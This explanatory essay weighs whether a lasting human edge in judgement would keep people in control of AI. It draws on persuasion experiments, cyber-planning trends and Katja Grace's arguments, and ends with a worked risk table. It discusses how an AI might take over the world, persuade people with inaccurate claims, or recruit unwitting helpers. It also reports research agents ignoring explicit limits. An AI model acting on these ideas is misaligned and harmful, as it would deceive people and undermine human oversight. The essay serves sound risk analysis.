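The AI seems to have won by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations that contained more factual claims changed people's minds more, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

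In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. The AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was too small to detect. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers about subjects on which they had little to lose. The experiments do not show that an AI could talk an engineer into ignoring a safety rule. But either the AI understood the participants or it could persuade them without understanding them, and neither possibility supports the hope that machines will be harmless because they cannot understand us.

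### Planning

To take control from people who resisted, a system would need to follow a long plan and adjust it when something went wrong. A machine can steer towards a result without consciously wanting to succeed. AISI says that its simulated attacks require sustained planning, and GPT-6.2 Astra typically worked towards a single goal for more than 15 hours. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. It measures length by how long a human expert would need. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend predicted.

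The research agents planned much less well. They rushed through the early stages, stuck with approaches that were not working and ignored explicit limits on the length of their papers. This may be because training works best where success is easy to measure. An attacker can easily check whether it has obtained a password, but it is hard to tell whether a research idea is worth another week, so models may have had more useful practice at hacking.

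An AI trying to take over the world would have to make many judgements that are hard to check, such as how governments would react or when to act openly, and it could not rehearse its plan under real conditions. If machines never learn to make such judgements well, they might be unable to take over even if they excel at programming, hacking and persuasion. Judgement is therefore a better candidate than consciousness or mathematical insight for an ability that only humans have and that would make people safer.

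### How people might keep control

A lasting advantage in judgement could let people stay in charge even if machines surpassed them at everything else. People can use AI as a tool, so a team of people with AI would have the machines' abilities as well as better judgement. If judgement decided the outcome of conflicts, the team would beat any AI system acting alone.

Grace makes a related argument without assuming that brains are special. She thinks we should compare AI agents with people who have the latest tools, not with people who lack them. An AI agent that made pictures would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022, who could use an image generator. If the gap between agents and people with tools is small, people will lose control more slowly, if at all, and will have more time to prevent it. Grace's argument allows the gap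 to grow later, while the superiority premise would add a reason to expect people to keep an advantage permanently.

Grace also doubts that intelligence alone brings power. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average American today, who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob is more powerful because he benefits from knowledge, tools and institutions that other people built over generations. An AI as clever as Alice would need access to them too, and people might not let it own property, earn wages or hold a position of authority. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his brilliance.

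Two of her other arguments concern how much AI systems could gain from being cleverer. The first is that employers may prefer people with simpler tools to an AI agent whose goals they cannot verify, even if the agent is somewhat better at the job. The second is that a cleverer machine could do little better than people at some tasks. No machine can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, and AI probably cannot forecast the weather much further ahead than people can, because the weather is chaotic.

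These are good reasons to doubt that a slightly superhuman system would take over the world immediately, though they would apply equally if brains were ordinary computers. Grace does not treat them as a guarantee. She guesses AI systems will be better than people at getting what they need from humanity's recorded knowledge and at coordinating with one another, and their ability to copy what they learn would help with both. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but sees no reason to think a catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely.

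People using AI do not always outperform AI alone. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often scored higher on their own than beginners did with the models' help, because the beginners did not use them to full effect. Experts would probably have contributed more. Still, a special human ability helps only if it improves the final decision more than human mistakes and delays worsen it.

People might also give up their advantage voluntarily, because competition can favour replacing a person with a machine that is faster or cheaper, even before it is as good. A country that waits for an officer to approve every shot could lose to one that lets its weapons fire at once, even if the officer's judgement is better. A company that has people check every decision may lose customers to a cheaper rival that does not.

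Not everyone with the special ability would use it to keep machines under control. Some people would sell their judgement to whoever paid, and a persuasive system with money could get help from people who did not know what they were working on. The defence would succeed only if enough people kept the ability, used it in time and stayed on the same side.

### How much the premise lowers the risk

The reassurance that the superiority premise can offer depends on how likely it is to be true and on how much safer people would be if it were. An illustration with invented numbers shows how the two combine. Suppose that the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is 10% if the premise is false and 2% if it is true. If *p* is the probability that the premise is true, then

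overall risk = (1 − *p*) × 10% + *p* × 2%

Someone who puts the risk at 10% if the premise is false and 2% if it is true, and who gives the premise a 10% chance of being true, should put the overall risk at 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2% = 9.2%. That is only slightly lower than if they were certain the premise was false. If they gave the premise a 50% chance of being true, the overall risk would be 6%.

The 2% figure is based on the assumption that most catastrophes would require the ability that machines lack. Someone who thinks machines could cause most catastrophes without it might put the risk at 8%, even if the premise is true. The table compares the two assumptions.

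| Probability that the premise is true | Overall risk if a true premise means 2% | Overall risk if a true premise means 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 9.8% |
| 50% | 6% | 9% |
| 90% | 2.8% | 8.2% |
| 100% | 2% | 8% |

Under the first assumption, a person would need to be 62.5% confident in the premise to halve their estimate of the risk. Under the second, even being certain of it would lower the estimate by only a fifth.
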